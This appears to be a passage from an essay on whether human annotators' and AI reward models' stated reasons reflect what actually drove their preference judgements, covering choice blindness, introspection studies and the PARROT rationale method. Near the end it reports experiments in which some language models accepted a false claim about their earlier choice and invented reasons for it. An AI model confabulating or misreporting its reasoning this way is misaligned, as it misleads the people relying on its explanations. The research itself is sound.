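The best-known evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who judged four different nightgowns.

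Another of their studies is closer to judging a chatbot's answers. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were much the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features seem worse. An annotator who dislikes an answer overall might likewise start to find its tone annoying, and then give tone as the reason.

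Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what causes their judgements. Instead, people infer a plausible cause, and they are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. This is a problem for developers who want to use annotators' reasons to stop a reward model from relying on surface features. An unsafe storage time is an obvious reason to reject an answer, but few people would think of bullet points as a reason to prefer one. Annotators may therefore leave out the influences that developers most need to know about.

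The studies don't show how often this happens, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may not even have been wrong. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people usually look at products from left to right. Someone who switches to the next pair unless its quality is worse will end up with the last of four identical pairs. They would then be choosing based on quality, and position would only have set the order of the comparisons. But even if the shoppers were right, their reasons would be no more useful for training, because "better quality" still wouldn't predict which pair they would choose if someone rearranged the stockings.

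People seem to know their reasons much better when the options have clearly listed attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding participants who did so only lowered the correlations to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

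Participants could have inferred their weights from their past choices. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. This is good evidence for collecting reasons, because it suggests people can report something about their preferences that is hard to infer from their choices alone.

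Annotators may be less accurate about their reasons than these participants were. The researchers told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose and gave them a list of the attributes, but annotators get no such list for a chatbot's answer. The researchers also didn't test influences outside the list, such as an option's position. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the other measures, including questionnaires about self-insight, predicted who would be accurate. A developer therefore couldn't find the most accurate annotators by asking how well they know themselves, but could test them with a similar set of choices.

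### Defending a choice they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people photographs of two faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected to only 13% of the swaps at the time. After the other swaps, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect the researchers called choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices.

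Later studies have reproduced the effect, but its size varies widely. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore objected to 16.9% of swapped faces at the time, though three quarters of the participants had reported a problem by the end. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports detection rates of 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers instead altered people's earlier ratings, and participants caught 40.5% of the changes.

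Many people may notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between paired photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and later identified more than 80% of the rest from a sheet showing all the pairs. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported, a sign of surprise. The ten participants who never objected during the experiment all said later that they had noticed. Nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choosing them.

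So people may know what they chose better than the original experiment suggested. But to a developer reading the explanations, a reason someone knowingly made up is no more informative than one they sincerely believe.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with people labelling AI outputs. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from an Anthropic dataset. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked why they thought it was better. The workers did not challenge 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

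The 91% probably overstates how many swaps the workers missed. The language models that coded the explanations counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said the response shown wasn't their choice. But some explanations fitted the worker's original choice, and 40% of workers showed some awareness of the swaps. The preferences may also have been weak, since the workers agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. The result shows that someone can write a specific, fluent reason for a choice they never made, so the quality of the writing is poor evidence that the reason is real. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the responses in ordinary annotation.

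Written reasons may also fail to expose accidental clicks. An annotator who clicks B by mistake and is then asked "You chose B. Why?" may defend B. In the photograph experiment, 13 people explained why they had let some swaps pass, and 11 of them had thought they had pressed the wrong key. A labelling page could reduce this risk by keeping both responses in view and letting annotators change their answer while they write.

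### When giving a reason changes the choice

Asking for a reason can also change what people prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The ratings of students who gave reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and giving reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion.

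Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who analyse their reasons focus on criteria that are easy to put into words, even if those aren't the best ones. In the second study, some students instead evaluated every attribute of every course. This also made their choices worse by the experts' standard, apparently because it made the courses seem more alike. The same could happen to annotators who score each response on several qualities before comparing them, as Nvidia's did.

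The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives several reasons for caution about the jam study. Taste is hard to describe without training. Most students also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have forgotten or mixed up some of the flavours. Five people in an early version of the study gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to be conclusive.

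A student who disagrees with experts about jam may still be right about which jam they like, so a better test is whether people are happy with their own choices. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* describes such a test by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in which participants picked a poster to hang at home, and those who had deliberated about the choice were less satisfied a few weeks later.

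These results seem to conflict with McDonnell and colleagues' finding that workers judged web pages more accurately when they had to copy out supporting sentences. But a web page contains evidence a worker can point to, and looking for it is part of judging the page well. There may be no such evidence for a poster's appeal. Asking for reasons is therefore more likely to help workers judge an answer about how long rice keeps than choose between two poems.

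Thinking about reasons can shift moral judgements too. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports experiments in which people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules when they judged dilemmas. The effect on their concern for consequences was inconsistent. If annotators react similarly, asking them for rationales will change some of their labels, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn somewhat different values even if it is not trained on the rationales.

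### Reasons written to fit a label

When a language model sees the label before it writes a rationale, it writes a justification for that label. It will look for something good about whichever response the prompt says won, such as its detail or layout. The rationale may be true, and may even match the annotator's reason, but only by luck or good guessing. The same applies to the rationales that Just and colleagues added to DPO.

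Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, try to make such rationales more trustworthy. Their method, PARROT, trains a reward model for generated images from ordinary preference labels in three steps:

1. A large "teacher" model sees the user's request, two images and the human preference. It compares the images on up to four aspects, such as faithfulness to the request, and writes a justification for each.
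2. The same teacher reads the images and the rationale again without the label. If it can't tell which image the person preferred, PARROT discards the rationale. About 72% pass.
3. A smaller "student" model learns to write the surviving rationales and the verdict from the request and images alone.

The mathematics treats the rationale as a hidden variable. Let $x$ be the request and images, $y$ the label, $z$ the rationale, $q$ the teacher's distribution over rationales when it knows the label, and $P_\theta$ the student. Training aims to raise a lower bound on the probability that the student gives to the human label:

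$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,P_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is high when the rationale makes the label easy to predict, and the filter checks for this. The second term is a penalty that grows as the student's rationales, written without seeing the label, differ more from the teacher's. The third step reduces this penalty by training the student to imitate the teacher.

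The filter can remove rationales that support the wrong image or are too vague to favour either one, but it can't distinguish the real reason from another that predicts the same label. Suppose PARROT worked on text, and the teacher explained the choice of A in the rice example by its brevity 70% of the time and by its safe storage time 30% of the time. If either rationale lets a reader pick A with probability 0.99, both contribute the same −0.01 to the first term and pass. The student then learns to cite brevity 70% of the time, whatever the annotator's actual reason was. Wang, Wei and colleagues explicitly call a rationale explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference, which is a weaker requirement than having caused it.

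False claims can also pass the check. If the teacher wrongly writes that the lettering in one image is distorted, it may make the same mistake when it checks the rationale. The format also makes the check easier to pass, because the teacher scores both images and names a winner for every aspect. Unless the researchers remove those lines before the check, the teacher can recover the label from them alone, whether or not the evidence supports it.

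Some of the 28% of rationales that fail may be for mistaken labels, which a developer would want to remove. Others may fail because people noticed or valued something that the teacher didn't, and removing those would shift the data towards the teacher's preferences.

The resulting reward model is nevertheless accurate. The table shows how often each model agreed with human preferences on two benchmarks:

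| Model | Generating images (MMRB2) | Editing images (GenAI-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32 billion parameters | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| 8-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's output without PARROT | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| 8-billion-parameter student trained with PARROT | 64.2% | 80.1% |

Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the difference between the two students to the way PARROT produces rationales. But PARROT also passes on human preferences that the teacher wouldn't have predicted by itself, so part of the gain could come from the labels. Training a student on the same labels without rationales would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the rationales.

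### Whether a model's reasons drive its verdict

The student model in PARROT writes its reasons before its verdict, so the verdict can depend on them but doesn't have to. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the verdicts contradicted the reasons.

Wu ran a version of the choice blindness experiment on 15 language models. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same response as direct and focused.

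Some of the models that did well seem to have relied on their own earlier text. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasons, the share of false claims that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly worse, while six still caught nearly all the false claims. A model can catch a false claim by rereading the conversation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it knows what led to its choice. Wu also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted concepts into models' internal processing, and even the best models detected them only 20% of the time.

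This evidence shows that models, like people, can write convincing reasons for verdicts they didn't reach, but not how often the reasons they give for their own verdicts are false. To measure that, a developer could edit a reward model's reasons before it gives its verdict. If the model writes that B's storage time is unsafe, and changing "unsafe" to "safe" never affects the verdict, then that sentence didn't decide it.

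### When the reason is better than the choice

A stated reason can be worth learning from even if it didn't cause the choice. Developers want models to act on what people value, and people's choices don't always reflect those values. Someone who picks an answer for its neat layout but cites its safety may still believe, on reflection, that safety matters more. If so, the stated reason is a better guide to their values than the choice. The shoppers who picked the stockings on the right presumably wouldn't want a shop to treat position as a sign of quality.

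Critiques depend even less on self-knowledge. "Ten days is unsafe" is a claim about rice, and it is true whatever led the annotator to write it. To guide a rewrite, a critique only has to identify something that needs fixing. Wang, Wei and colleagues also used their reward model's critiques to rewrite the prompts for disappointing images, and on several benchmarks this improved the images at least as much as reinforcement learning did.

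It is hard to know whether someone really endorses the rationale they wrote. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes people form while analysing their reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but argue that they can still have bad consequences, as with the posters. Defending a choice can also create the preference it is supposed to explain. Wu cites studies in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. An annotator's agreement with their own rationale a minute after writing it is therefore little new evidence that they endorse it. It would be better to ask again later, showing them both responses and the relevant facts without reminding them what they chose.

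Suppose an annotator chooses B, the long answer with the ten-day limit, and writes: "B is better because avoiding food poisoning matters most, and B covers cooling and reheating." The label favours B, but by the standard in the rationale A should win. What a learner should do depends on how it interprets the reason:

| Interpretation | What the learner should do |
|---|---|
| The annotator liked B's length or layout and made up the reason | Train on "B is better" and ignore the rationale |
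| The annotator did choose B for safety, but didn't know that ten days is too long | Learn that safety matters, and change the label to A |
| The annotator may endorse safety on reflection, whatever caused the choice | Explain that ten days is unsafe, ask again, and train on the new answer |

Asking the annotator again is useful under all three interpretations. An annotator who chose B for safety should switch to A once they know the facts, and so should one who was drawn to B's layout but, on reflection, cares more about safety. The developer doesn't need to know which happened, because A is the right label either way. If the annotator still prefers B, the rationale didn't express what they value most, and the original label was a fair record of their preference. The developer may still refuse to train a model to give unsafe advice, but that would be the developer's decision, not something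 learned from the annotator.

Asking everyone twice would be expensive, so a developer could ask only a sample of annotators again. If 80 of 100 annotators with this kind of conflict switched to A, similar pairs could get a soft label of 0.8 in favour of A, which would train the reward model to score A about 1.4 higher than the other response. Training on the original labels would have taught it to score A lower.

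There may be no missing fact to supply when an annotator compares two poems. If they choose one poem but write that the other has more original imagery, they may have mentioned originality because it was easier to describe than what they liked. The jam and poster studies suggest trusting the choice and leaving the rationale out of training unless the annotator still agrees with it after rereading both poems.
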